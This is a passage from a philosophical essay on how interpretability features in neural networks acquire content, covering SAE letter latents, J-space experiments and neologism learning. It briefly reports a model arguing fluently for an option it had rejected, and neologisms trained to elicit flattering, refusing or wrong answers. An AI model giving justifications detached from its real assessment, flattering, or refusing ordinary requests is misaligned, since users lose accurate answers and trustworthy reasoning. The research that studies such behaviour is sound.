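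Usually about 25 of these directions are active at a time. The part of the activations they account for, which the researchers call the J-space, never explains more than 10% of the variance, but it has a large effect on the model's output. The researchers split the vectors for various concepts into a part inside the J-space, with 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then swapped in one part of another item's vector. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the J-space part and in 5% when they swapped the remainder.

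The J-space also seems to contain steps in the model's reasoning. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers 8, although the word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers found "spider" in the J-space, and when they replaced it with "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the intended answer in 70% of cases.

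Another experiment closely resembles a test of Evans's constraint. The researchers took four countries, four months, four animals and four number words. For each group they wrote four prompts, such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak". Then they swapped the strengths of two directions in the model's activations and left everything else unchanged. For example, activations with strength 6 along "France" and 1 along "China" would now have 1 along "France" and 6 along "China". If the model uses one representation of a country whenever it thinks about that country, the same swap should change its answers about France's capital, language and continent to China's.

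The intended answer became the most likely one in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101. Most failures occurred where the original concept was barely present in the J-space, as with number words. The model may represent small numbers elsewhere, or in a form that the method doesn't detect. The successful swaps show that some representations, especially those of countries, can combine with many others as the constraint requires. The experiment doesn't show that every combination works. It also doesn't show how the model connects concepts, because finding "spider", "legs" and "eight" in the J-space doesn't reveal the relations between them.

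Another result concerns the demand for justification. The researchers had the model choose between outcomes with no obviously right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then began its reply with the option it had rejected. In 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option, though "BUT" was prominent in its J-space. A person told to defend the other side in a debate would do the same, but the result shows that a fluent justification need not express the model's own assessment. On the most demanding view, the model's ability to write justifications is therefore weak evidence that it has concepts.

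These results come from the company that makes the models. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is an outside commentary by two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when it is available to many processes in the brain at once. They exchanged questions with one of the researchers during the work, which changed partly in response, so their commentary isn't an independent replication.

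### Information that feeds a concept-using system

Evans holds that information from the senses becomes conscious only when it feeds a system that applies concepts. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on felt experience, but their results suggest a similar division in language models, where information can guide what a model does without being available for report or reasoning.

In one experiment, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's J-space while it processed a Spanish passage. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. Results were similar across eight passages.

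In another experiment, the model continued a text whose lines were all about the same length. To break its lines in the right place, it has to keep track of the number of characters. No numbers appeared in the J-space, and a swap that would have changed any count in the forties to one in the sixties had no effect on where the lines broke. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to blindsight, which was also Evans's example.

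The count is a feature with a familiar content that the model can also put into words. Before the model is asked about the line's length, the count resembles a zero-crossing, because it guides processing that the rest of the system can't draw on. But asking a person about her zero-crossings never makes them available to thought, whereas asking the model about the line's length can. State nonconceptualism describes this naturally, since the model represents the length both times but only one state lets it use the content freely. A content nonconceptualist could reply that a count used only for breaking lines is more like a sense of running out of room than a thought about the number 46. Both sides can accept the experimental finding that the two states play different roles in the model.

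The comparison with Evans has other weaknesses. On his account, sensory information is input to the concept-using system, whereas in the model, according to Gurnee and colleagues, the J-space re-encodes the information in verbal form. Their method also finds only directions for single tokens, so everything it identifies has a name by design. A concept that takes several words to name, such as "prompt injection", shows up as separate pieces at best. A feature's absence from the J-space therefore doesn't show that the model has no concept for it. The model might use a concept freely in its reasoning even though no token names it, as people think about shapes and movements they can't describe.

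Gurnee and colleagues may have come across such cases. At some positions, the tokens the method ranks highest make no sense to them. They don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a single-token name, or contents they don't recognise.

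## Whether a feature has one content or several

A labeler may have no candidate for what a feature represents, because the words closest to it make no sense together, or too many candidates, because several descriptions fit everything the feature does. Bergman (2024) defines the second problem in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*. A theory of content is indeterminate if some representation meets its conditions for having two or more different contents. In his toy theory, a state represents every fact that helped to cause it. Bergman thinks that his mother is tall partly because she is 180 cm tall, and partly because he is at his parents' house for Christmas, which led him to think about her height. On the toy theory, his thought has both contents. The theory still rules out many contents, such as Neil Armstrong's walk on the Moon, which played no part in causing the thought.

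Nobody holds a theory that simple, but more serious theories have trouble with the same kind of case. For a single feature, we may not know whether its odd responses are errors, which link in the causal chain it represents, or how finely to describe what it responds to.

### Flies, pellets and frog food

A frog snaps at passing flies, but it also snaps at passing BB pellets. We could say that its visual state represents flies and is wrong about pellets. We could also say that the state represents flies or pellets and is right both times. Philosophers call this Fodor's disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) lists it among the problems that any theory of representation must face. The answer from selection is the same as for the gel bubbles in the lesion photographs. On this answer, the frog's state represents flies because snapping at flies fed its ancestors and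 snapping at pellets did not.

It is harder to say which link in a causal chain a state represents. A fly reflects light, the light forms an image on the frog's retina, and the image sets off the nerve activity that moves the tongue. The activity depends on every link, so we need a reason to say that it represents the fly rather than the image. In *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner points out that any state tracks nearby evidence more reliably than the distant thing. Suppose we recognise cows by their looks, their moos and the smell of manure. Someone could fool us by dressing up a horse as a cow, playing moos from a hidden loudspeaker and splashing manure about. If content were whatever a state tracks most reliably, we would never represent cows, only cowish looks, sounds and smells.

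Neander's solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* presents it, relies on an asymmetry between means and ends. Evolution favoured frogs that responded to certain patterns of light because, by doing so, they responded to small dark things flying past. They did not respond to the flying things as a means of responding to the light. So the frog's state represents the flying thing and not the light. The same reasoning would let a feature in the lesion classifier represent the texture T on the skin and not a pattern of pixels. But if a thickened layer of cells under the skin produces T, the classifier also responds to T as a means of responding to the cells, and it is not obvious why the feature should represent T and not the cells.

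Even when we know which thing a state represents, we may not know under what description. The fly a frog snaps at is also an insect, a piece of frog food and a small dark moving thing. Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine which of these properties the frog's state represents if they always occur together in its habitat, because snapping at things with one property is then as useful as snapping at things with another. His opponents reply that selection favours a trait because of what the trait causes. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so the function of a heart is to pump.

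This reply works better for the thumping heart than for the frog. The frog's ancestors got food by detecting small dark moving things, so detecting them and swallowing something nutritious both helped the ancestors survive. Selection often favours a trait for a chain of effects like this. In the encyclopedia's example, a gene changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin, which lets the animal take up more oxygen, move to higher ground, graze on richer summer pasture and so stay healthier. All of these effects helped the gene spread, so it is hard to single out one as its function.

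Fodor also gives examples of pairs of properties where nothing could have one without the other. Every closed flat figure with three straight sides has three angles, and vice versa, so no history of selection could favour detecting one over detecting the other. One answer is that properties with the same causal powers are the same property, and that "three-sided" and "three-angled" are two vehicles for representing it, which differ in something other than what they refer to.

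### Latents for letters

Letters make a good test case because the category "begins with b", unlike frog food, has a complete and undisputed list of members. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* used 168,964 tokens from the vocabulary of Gemma 2 2B in its letter study, all made up of English letters with or without a space in front. The researchers put two lines of examples before each token, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and recorded the model's activations at the token after layer 12. They fed these activations to 36 sparse autoencoders, which differed in type, size and how many latents they let fire at once.

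For each autoencoder and each letter, they looked for the latent most specific to that letter. A latent covers a letter if it fires on at least 70% of the tokens that begin with it, and of all the latents that cover a letter, they took the one that fires on the fewest tokens. Two measures then describe how well this latent fits the letter:

recall = (tokens that begin with the letter and activate the latent) / (tokens that begin with the letter)

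precision = (tokens that begin with the letter and activate the latent) / (tokens that activate the latent)

The researchers counted a latent as matching its letter if its precision was also at least 70%. Only about 50 of the 936 autoencoder-letter pairs met this standard, the 5% mentioned earlier. In another 55% of pairs, the latent covered only its own letter but fired on too many other tokens to count as a match. In most of the remaining pairs, the latent also covered at least one other letter, or no suitable latent existed.

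For the 55%, median recall is 0.97, and the latent typically fires on 2.7 times as many tokens as begin with the letter. If 1,000 tokens begin with b, the latent fires on about 970 of them and on 1,730 others, so its precision is about 970/2,700, or 36%. This figure is rough because it combines two medians, but it is so far below 70% that a somewhat looser threshold would not make the typical latent a match. The rule for choosing latents does not explain the result either. When the researchers instead chose the latent with the highest F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), still only 5% of the pairs matched.

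Each letter's latent also fires on 25–90% of the tokens that have the letter in second place but not in first, and on only 3–27% of those that have it in neither place. The researchers therefore describe the category as roughly "the letter near the start", but their own examples don't fit that description very well. The latent for b also fires on "getBean" and "listBox", where the b comes fourth and fifth. In both tokens it begins the second of two joined words, which suggests a different description. None of the simple descriptions that the researchers tried, such as "contains the letter", and none of the rules that a language model wrote for the purpose had an F1 score above 0.65 over the whole vocabulary.

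The latents also miss some words. The latent for b often does not activate on Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber", apparently because the model represents their first letter only weakly. So the latent's category depends partly on a word's spelling and partly on its language.

The study covers only one task and isolated tokens, and the second-letter analysis was devised after the first results were known. It also counts weak and strong activations the same, though a latent might fire strongly on "bread" and only faintly on "getBean". Still, it gives an example of a latent that people would label "begins with b", even though most of the words it fires on begin with other letters.

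### Does the latent make mistakes?

We can say that the latent represents "begins with b" and is wrong about "getBean", or that it represents something wider that has no ordinary English name and is right. Theories of content differ on which description is correct, and we can't apply some of them without facts that the study did not collect.

On Fodor's theory, the latent represents "begins with b" if its response to "getBean" depends on its response to words like "bread" but not the other way round. Researchers can test this by editing the latent, although nobody can rewire a frog in the same way. The latent adds a constant bᵢ to the reading rᵢ · h and fires only if the sum exceeds a threshold. If "bread" gives a reading of 9, "getBean" gives 4, bᵢ is −3 and the threshold is zero, the activations are 6 and 1. Lowering bᵢ to −5 stops the latent firing on "getBean" and leaves "bread" at 4,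 but no value of bᵢ stops it firing on "bread" while it still fires on "getBean". This looks like the asymmetry that Fodor requires. But researchers could instead change the direction rᵢ so that it ignores whatever distinguishes "bread" from "getBean", and this might weaken the response to "bread" more. Whether the latent meets Fodor's condition therefore depends on which edit counts, and his theory gives no rule for choosing.

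On Neander's theory, a state can't represent a difference that the system doesn't register. Frogs can't see whether a speck is nutritious, so their visual state doesn't represent food. The b latent likewise doesn't register whether the b comes first, so it represents the wider category, and its response to "getBean" is correct. The latent would still be wrong if it responded to a token with no b near the relevant place. But training selected the language model's activations, not the latent, which a second network found afterwards. Neander's verdict therefore applies to the latent only if the latent corresponds to something the language model itself uses.

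On Millikan's account, a latent's content depends on what later parts of the system need. If the layers after layer 12 use the latent only to name a word's first letter, they succeed when the word begins with b, so activating on "getBean" is an error. If the model also uses the latent to continue a list of variable names, for example, that use may succeed whenever any part of the name begins with b. The latent could then have two contents, one for each use. Researchers could look for evidence by asking the model which letter "getBean" begins with while the b latent is active. If it answers "g", the latent's activity alone isn't enough to make the later layers name b as the first letter.

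Neander and Millikan can disagree about what a state represents even when all the facts are known. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu, in which a mutation produces a brain state that responds to red. The kimu enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red, and so happen to avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Neander's theory the state represents red. On Millikan's it represents a place with fewer snorf, because reaching such a place is how the kimu benefited from the state. Pietroski objects that if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly go to it, and that a modern kimu may never have seen a snorf. Millikan accepts the consequence. She thinks a state need not represent what causes it, since a tortoise can represent something as food although nutritional value is invisible.

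The same divergence is likely in networks, because a latent reads from one direction and writes to another. Liu and Deng compared both directions with the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B. In the early layers, the read direction very often picked out a coherent group of input tokens, but this became rare after the first third of the network. The write direction hardly ever favoured a coherent group of output tokens in the early layers, but did so for over half of the latents in the last layer. A label based on the passages that activate a latent describes what the latent reads, which is what matters for Neander. Millikan's question is about the latent's effect on later layers, which those passages don't show.

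On Shea's account, a latent's content depends on which of its correlations explains the model's success at its task. Information that there is a b near the start of a word would help the model name the first letter if other latents supplied the rest, much as NETtalk's division into vowels and consonants was a step towards pronunciation. The latent would then represent this wider category, and its response to "getBean" would not be an error. The study partly tested this idea by combining each letter's main latent with up to four others and counting only the tokens on which all of them fired. In five autoencoders examined closely, this improved the F1 score for the letter by only 0.01 to 0.11. A simple linear classifier that read the model's activations directly could name the first letter 95.8% of the time, so the model has information about the first letter that the firing of a few latents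 doesn't capture. Shea's account leaves the latent's content open until someone finds out how the model uses this information.

The distinction between near and far causes matters here too. A language model receives each token as an index number, not as letters, and has to learn from text how people spell the corresponding word. One could therefore say that the latent represents only that the current number is on a certain long list, in which case it would never be wrong. Neander's reasoning about means and ends supports the view that it represents spelling, if training rewarded the model for responding to numbers only because of the words they stand for.

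### Why examples leave the category open

Labelers infer a category from examples, and any set of examples fits more than one category. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit", or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing at more rabbits doesn't settle which meaning is right, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also its parts and its stages.

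The same problem arises for networks, as in Räz's example of the plane that could also be a tube. Both descriptions use ordinary English words, so a lack of vocabulary does not cause the problem.

For the b latent, the labeler can choose from at least three descriptions. In the table, "getBean" and "listBox" come from the study and the other tokens are illustrations.

| Token | Begins with b | Has b among its first two letters | Has a part that begins with b |
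|---|---|---|---|
| bread | yes | yes | yes |
| Berlin | yes | yes | yes |
| about | no | yes | no |
| getBean | no | no | yes |
| listBox | no | no | yes |

If the passages that activate the latent most strongly contain only words like "bread" and "Berlin", all three descriptions fit, and most people would write the first. More examples can separate these three, but there will always be other descriptions that agree on every example tried. "Begins with b" and "begins with b or with the Cyrillic letter Б" agree on all 168,964 tokens, because none of them is Cyrillic. Researchers could test every token in the vocabulary, but not every text in which a token might occur.

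Nelson Goodman's "grue" raises the same problem for past success as for past examples. In Bergman's version for the frog, the specks it catches until some future date are insects, which feed it. After that date they are BB gun pellets, which pass harmlessly through it, and a researcher gives it food for each one it catches. Every successful catch so far fits the pattern "insect before the date or pellet after it", so a theory that derives content from past success needs a reason to exclude that pattern.

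Even when a label's meaning is clear, as with "contains b", checking it against the latent does not settle whether the latent has one content, because the check is less informative than it looks. One rule that a language model wrote for the b latent scored 0.93 on tokens the model had not seen, but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The unseen tokens came in equal numbers from inside and outside the latent's category, which inflates the scores of broad rules. If a latent fires on 100 of 1,000 tokens, for example, a rule might accept 90 of those and 90 of the other 900. In a sample of 100 tokens from each group, the rule accepts about 90 tokens that activate the latent and 10 that do not, so about 90% of the tokens it accepts are right. In the whole vocabulary it accepts 90 of each, so only half are right.

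The researchers also tested whether the rule for each of these letter latents leads back to the same latent. They collected the tokens that the rule accepts and looked for the smallest latent that covers them. This recovered the original latent only 26% of the time. Choosing the best-fitting latent instead raised the figure to 66%.

A word can have the same problem. In Saul Kripke's example, someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 could have meant "plus" or "quus", a function that gives the same results for those numbers and different results for larger ones. Whatever makes it true that she meant "plus" is a fact about her. Labeling a latent "begins with b" tells readers what the labeler means by the phrase, but it does not make the latent represent that.

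Räz recommends applying several imperfect methods to the same network, because a concept found by all of them is less likely to be an artefact of any one method. This can remove many bad labels, but methods that all compare the network with human categories could all give the label "plane" and miss the same alternative.

### Whether some properties are better candidates

David Lewis gave an influential answer to puzzles of this kind in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983). He held that some properties are more natural than others, in the sense that things that share them really resemble one another. Green things are alike in a way that grue things are not. On his view, if two interpretations of a speaker fit her behaviour equally well, the better one has her thinking and talking about more natural properties. So a speaker who uses the word "green" means green, even if nothing in her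 past use of the word rules out grue.

Bergman thinks that theories based on selection can use the same idea. A frog's present situation has to resemble the ones in which its ancestors succeeded, and a situation involving a pellet after a certain date resembles those only in a contrived respect. He adds that many philosophical problems require some distinction between real and contrived resemblance, so these theories don't have to explain it on their own.

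Lewis took the most natural properties to be those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and other properties to be less natural the longer their definitions in those terms would have to be. This standard does not favour human categories as such, so a property of protein chains that biologists have never noticed could be more natural than many they have named. If a Boltz-1 latent fits both that property and a clumsy description in familiar words, Lewis's rule favours the unnamed property.

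Letters are different, because spelling is a human convention. "Begins with b" and "has b among its first two letters" are both very far from physics and about equally simple. Naturalness rules out the category "begins with b before a certain date or with c after it", but it doesn't settle whether the latent misclassifies the word "about".

One could measure naturalness in another way. If natural categories are those that people find easy, the rule favours human categories by definition, and every puzzling latent gets the nearest familiar label, much as network dissection assigns labels from a fixed list. If they are those that are easy for the network, the best candidate for each latent might be exactly the set of inputs that activates it, in which case no latent could ever be wrong. Neither measure gives an independent reason to prefer one candidate over another.

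The letter study offers some evidence about how far the two kinds of ease agree. The researchers took pairs of human categories in which one contains the other, as "begins with t" contains "begins with tw", and checked whether the corresponding latents were nested in the same way. They were in only 0.8% of 58,104 cases. In one autoencoder, the latent nearest to "begins with tw" was the one for w, which doesn't lie inside the one for t. Starting from the latents instead, the researchers looked for ones that lie inside a broader but still specialised latent. In 70% of a sample of 40 such pairs, a person would recognise the relation. The latents for Reuters and CNN, for example, lie inside one for news media. Most latents, however, had no specialised latent above them. So the autoencoders reproduce few of the groupings people already use, though people can understand many of the groupings the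 autoencoders find.

### Different latents from the same activations

So far we have assumed that there is a definite latent whose content we want to know. Paulo and Belrose (2025) cast doubt on this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained autoencoders on the same activations, changing only the random initialization. When the autoencoders had 131,000 latents and were trained on activations from part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between runs. Autoencoders that keep the K largest latents varied more between runs than those that penalise activity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that we should regard the latents as a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

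Two training runs can differ without either being wrong. Suppose part of a network's activity lies in a plane, and one input puts it at the point (3, 4). An autoencoder with latents along the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs the point with strengths 3 and 4. Another, with latents along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), reconstructs it with strengths of about 4.95 and 0.71. If the network's activity is spread evenly around the plane, training favors neither pair of directions, and which pair an autoencoder learns depends on its random starting point.

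Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found something like this in practice. They estimated how likely a latent similar to each one was to appear in another run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and to predict text. The unstable ones mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. Different runs tended to recover the same small subspaces, such as a plane, and divide them up differently, so the unstable latents weren't just noise. In an artificial model with known features, the autoencoders found the right subspace but no unique set of latents within it.

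On theories that base content on training, any content here belongs to the plane, or to points and distances within it, because training shaped how the network uses the whole plane. An autoencoder's random starting point can't give one direction in the plane a function that its neighbours lack, so a single unstable latent may have no content of its own. A stable latent is a better candidate, but its stability doesn't determine which content it has. A latent that reappears in every run could still fire on both "bread" and "getBean".

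The settings that researchers choose also affect how many letters a latent responds to, counting a letter if the latent fires on at least half of its tokens. In the letter study, the main latent for a letter in the largest autoencoders of one type responded to 8.9 letters on average when 640 latents could fire at once. With the same model and tokens, it responded to only one letter when the limit was 160.

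### A content less definite than a word

Most philosophers treat indeterminacy as a defect in a theory of content. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that existing theories fail to remove it and proposes a version based on explanation that he thinks can. Bergman suggests instead that some representations have several contents, so a theory that assigns them only one is incomplete. A representation's indeterminacy profile, in his terms, is the set of contents that a theory allows it to have.

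An obvious objection is that if the frog's state has no single content, it seems to have no definite conditions for error, and we can't explain the frog's behaviour by what the state represents. Bergman answers that each content in the profile has its own standard of correctness. When the frog snaps at a pellet, its state is correct as a representation of a speck but mistaken as a representation of an insect. The contents also explain different things. The state is a more reliable sign of specks than of insects, but snapping makes more sense if the speck is an insect. Bergman agrees with Egan that which content people mention depends on what they want to explain, but he thinks the profile limits what they can truthfully say, whereas Egan treats the choice as part of the gloss.

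One drawback of Bergman's view is that he has to separate being correct from being true, although people usually suppose that a representation is either true or false. Another is that the simplest version of his theory allows the frog's state to represent an image on the frog's own retina, which almost nobody accepts. He leaves open whether to accept this or to narrow the theory. He also cannot rely on the familiar vagueness of words like "tall", because he concludes that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon. A vague word has no sharp boundary, whereas the frog's state has several contents, each of which may be sharp.

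The idea suits the b latent better than it suits beliefs, which usually seem to have one content that everyone can state. The latent's profile might include "begins with b" and one or two of the wider categories, but not "begins with c" or "names a country". A response to "bread" would be correct by every standard in the profile, and a response to a word with no b would be wrong by all of them. Responses to "about" and "getBean" would be correct by some standards and wrong by others, and no further fact would decide between the standards. "Begins with b" would then be a fair label, but more precise than the latent's content.

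## How to say what a feature represents when no word fits

A feature could also have one definite content that our words don't fit. Jacob Beck, who argued that a pigeon's sense of number is nonconceptual, takes a similar view of animal thought in general. In *Why we can't say what animals think* (2013), he assumes that animals have thoughts and asks why we can't say exactly what they are.

### Beck's four explanations

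Beck considers four explanations for why we struggle to say what animals think. Scientists may need more time. Animals can't talk, so they can't correct our guesses. They may think about things we have no concepts for. Or their thoughts may have a format unlike that of language, as a picture does. He thinks the last explanation is the most likely.

In a popular article, *Can we really know what animals are thinking?* (2019), Beck compares animal thought with the *Mona Lisa*. We can describe the painting approximately, but even a very detailed description would not be a translation of it. He means that animals don't think in sentences like ours, not that they think in pictures. Even Sarah, a chimpanzee who learned a rudimentary language with great effort, never mastered the grammar that three-year-old children pick up easily.

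"Ten pecks" is too precise a description of what a pigeon represents after 10 pecks, because the pigeon can barely tell 10 from 11. "About ten pecks" is closer, but it leaves out how blurred the representation is, and it belongs to a language in which we can compare any two numbers.

Format matters for neural networks too, but it can't explain why some features are harder to label than others. The Golden Gate Bridge direction has the same format as any unlabeled direction in the same layer, yet almost anyone can label it. An unlabeled direction may represent nothing, or a mixture of things. If it represents one definite thing, the natural explanation for why it is harder to label is that its content is different. Cappelen and Dever's factor that links hospital patients with migratory birds would be hard to describe in any format.

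Researchers can ask language models questions, so an inability to speak doesn't explain much of the difficulty in describing their features. Boltz-1, which predicts molecular structures, can't answer questions any more than a pigeon can. If the obstacle is a feature's format, a graph may succeed where a sentence fails. If the obstacle is its content, someone has to acquire a new concept or find a way to manage without it.

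### Pointing at examples

The simplest way to specify a kind without a word for it is to show examples and say "that kind of thing". For a feature, researchers would collect inputs that activate it and, ideally, similar inputs that don't. A dermatologist could study 20 photographs that activate the lesion classifier's feature for the texture T alongside 20 of similar lesions that don't. If she can then sort new photographs correctly, she can think of "that texture" and recognise it again, as Kelly required for having a demonstrative concept.

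The examples have to be good, though. One in 20 of the photographs that activate this feature shows gel bubbles and not T, so if she studies 20 of them chosen at random, the chance that at least one shows bubbles is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. To leave the bubbles out, she has to know already that the feature activates on them by mistake, and whether it is a mistake depends on what the feature represents. Even a perfect set of examples fits more than one kind, as with the latent for the letter b.

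Pointing also relies on the observer's senses, which are little help in recognising the proteins that activate a Boltz-1 latent. A biologist could instead use the latent to identify them and say it represents "whatever makes this latent fire", but then its firing could never be a mistake.

### Stating when the feature is accurate

In *A Study of Concepts*, Peacocke specifies what an experience represents by describing the surfaces around the perceiver point by point, without relying on examples. He calls this scenario content. The theorist first chooses an origin, such as the centre of the perceiver's chest, and three axes, such as up and down, left and right, and front and back. If the perceiver is looking at an oddly shaped rock, the theorist might then record a surface 3 metres ahead that slopes away at 40 degrees, another just to the left of it that slopes at 45 degrees, and so on, without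 needing a word for the rock's shape. If the perceiver can't tell 3 metres from 3.1, the description allows either. The experience is accurate if the real surroundings fit the description.

Biologists could do the same for a latent in a protein model. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and in one common arrangement an oxygen atom in each amino acid lies about 3 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from a nitrogen atom in the amino acid four places further along. Chemists call this an alpha helix. If biologists had no name for it, they could still use just the concepts of an atom, a distance and a position in a chain to say that a latent is accurate when these distances hold for, say, six amino acids in a row.

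The method works well for proteins and visible surfaces because points and distances are enough to describe them. Text has no equally obvious set of basic terms for describing it. Researchers could use letters and positions to describe a feature that responds to spelling, but hardly one that responds to tone.

A theorist also has to discover the conditions under which the latent is accurate before she can state them, and distinguish them from the conditions under which it merely fires. If the accuracy conditions involve 10,000 distances, she can list them all without anyone understanding what the proteins have in common.

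Scenario content also leaves out some of the ways a perceiver can see the same scene. A figure seen first as a square and then as a diamond fills the same points in space both times. Peacocke therefore added a second layer, protopropositional content, which includes properties such as symmetry about a certain line. If two features responded to the same proteins but the network used them differently, a description of their accuracy conditions would need a similar addition.

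### Giving a position on a scale

In 1739 David Hume imagined a man who has seen every shade of blue except one. If the man saw all the other shades laid out from darkest to lightest, he would notice a gap, and Hume thought the man could imagine the missing shade. We can specify the shade by its place between its neighbours, without a name or a sample.

Paul Churchland proposed that a pattern of activity in a network gets its content from its position relative to the network's other patterns. Peter Gärdenfors, in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), treats properties as regions in a space whose dimensions are qualities, such as hue, brightness and saturation. He suggests that natural properties occupy convex regions, which means that if two shades are red, every shade between them is red too. This would rule out many contrived categories, such as "dark green or pale pink", as candidates for what a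 feature represents.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example from a language model. It studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model has to predict when the next word won't fit, but it receives only a list of token numbers, so it can't see the page. In one example, the width is 50 characters and the line has reached 42. Adding "aluminum" with its space and full stop would bring the line to 52, so the model starts a new one.

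The researchers broke ordinary prose into lines of different widths, from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. They found ten features whose activity depends on how many characters the line has so far. Each is active over a range of counts, and the ranges overlap and widen as the counts rise. Usually two or three features are active at once. One seemed to fire between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65.

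A labeler who saw only one of these features might write "middle of a line", which would be wrong for both wide and narrow lines. The features are easier to interpret together. If the 35–55 feature is active without the 45–65 feature, the count is probably below 45, and their relative strengths narrow it down further. The ranges are only rough, since both features were active at the word that ended at 42 characters, so calling the 45–65 feature's activity there a mistake would put too much trust in the label.

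An even simpler description is that the model represents the count as a position on a curve. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in only six dimensions. The ten features mark places along this curve. The curve keeps neighbouring counts apart without the huge activations that a straight line would need for large counts.

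To check that the model uses the curve, the researchers replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts, only within the six dimensions. This changed whether the model started a new line. Erasing those dimensions greatly affected its predictions only where the next token was a line break.

This gives the features contents that no ordinary word expresses and that are as definite as the model's own precision allows. A classifier the researchers trained to read the count from the activations was typically off by about five characters. But they could lay out the curve because they already knew what to count, and they acknowledge that the approach becomes difficult when the quantity is hard to parametrise.

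If nobody knows what a scale measures, a feature's position on it may not be enough to say what the feature represents. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected to Churchland that a position in a space has content only if the dimensions already do. Laakso and Cottrell answered part of this objection in their work on colour networks. They compared networks by the distances between their activations for the same inputs, so they didn't need to know what any dimension meant.

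Distances can leave several interpretations open, however. Suppose a network arranges 12 unfamiliar properties evenly around a ring. We can match the ring to a clock face in 24 ways that preserve every distance, because we can start at any of the 12 places and go in either direction. We need to identify at least two properties by other means, such as pointing at examples, before we can work out the rest from the ring. If the arrangement were uneven, the distances alone might be enough to match every property.

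### Coining a word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for concepts that machines have and we lack, and for human concepts that we want machines to grasp. They think people and machines conceive of things differently even when the same word seems to fit both. They would call a neuron that tracks whether a text is positive something like "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that it may differ from the human concept in ways nobody has examined.

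One objection is that we can describe any concept in existing words if we use enough of them. The three researchers grant that this may be true, but they point out that long descriptions don't combine well, while a short word like "house" lets us make "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a good reason to name a feature, but it doesn't help anyone who can't produce the long description.

Researchers have also proposed teaching a language model a new word. The model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Researchers add a token with a new embedding and put it into prompts such as "Give me a ~ answer", where ~ stands for the new token. They pair each prompt with one response that shows the intended quality and one that doesn't, then adjust only the new embedding to make the intended response more probable.

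Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT with seven kinds of answer. They trained each word on 2,100 examples and measured how much of the difference between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples the word produced:

score = (behaviour with the word − usual behaviour) / (behaviour in the training examples − usual behaviour)

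For example, Gemma's answers usually averaged 42.9 sentences, and the one-sentence training examples averaged 1.2. The new word scored 98%, meaning that it closed 98% of this gap, so answers had about 2 sentences. The average score over the seven words was 92%.

The researchers then asked Gemma what its new words meant. It had never seen a description of them, only examples of the answers. They asked it for synonyms. They also asked it 12 open questions and had a stronger model summarise the replies as a longer description. To check the synonyms and descriptions, they substituted them for the new word in the prompt and measured the effect on the same scale. They call this plug-in evaluation.

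| Kind of answer | Word the embedding started from | Synonyms Gemma gave | Score of new word | Score of long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | accurate | detailed, extensive, lengthy, prolific | 36% | 39% |
| Short | accurate | exact, precise, accurate, identical | 105% | 110% |
| One sentence | accurate | statement, declaration, record, text | 98% | 98% |
| Often uses "like" | single | solitary, lone, isolated, single | 103% | 32% |
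| Flattering | single | unmatched, unrivaled, uncommon, unique | 103% | 100% |
| Refusing | single | ineffective, unproductive, inefficient, nonfunctional | 95% | 76% |
| Wrong | single | small, tiny, little, mini | 103% | 127% |

The long descriptions did well, with an average of 83%. The best synonym for each word averaged only 39%.

Some of the synonyms, which Hewitt and colleagues call machine-only synonyms, look unrelated to the behaviour but still produce it. In an earlier, informal experiment, Gemma had offered "lack" as a synonym for a word trained on one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the training examples. "Lack" also shortened the median answer from Google's larger Gemini-2.5-Flash from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt adds in the blog post *Discussing Learned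 Concepts with Language Models* that "lack" describes the new word better than "single-sentence" does, because a plain request for one sentence doesn't produce the same terse tone.

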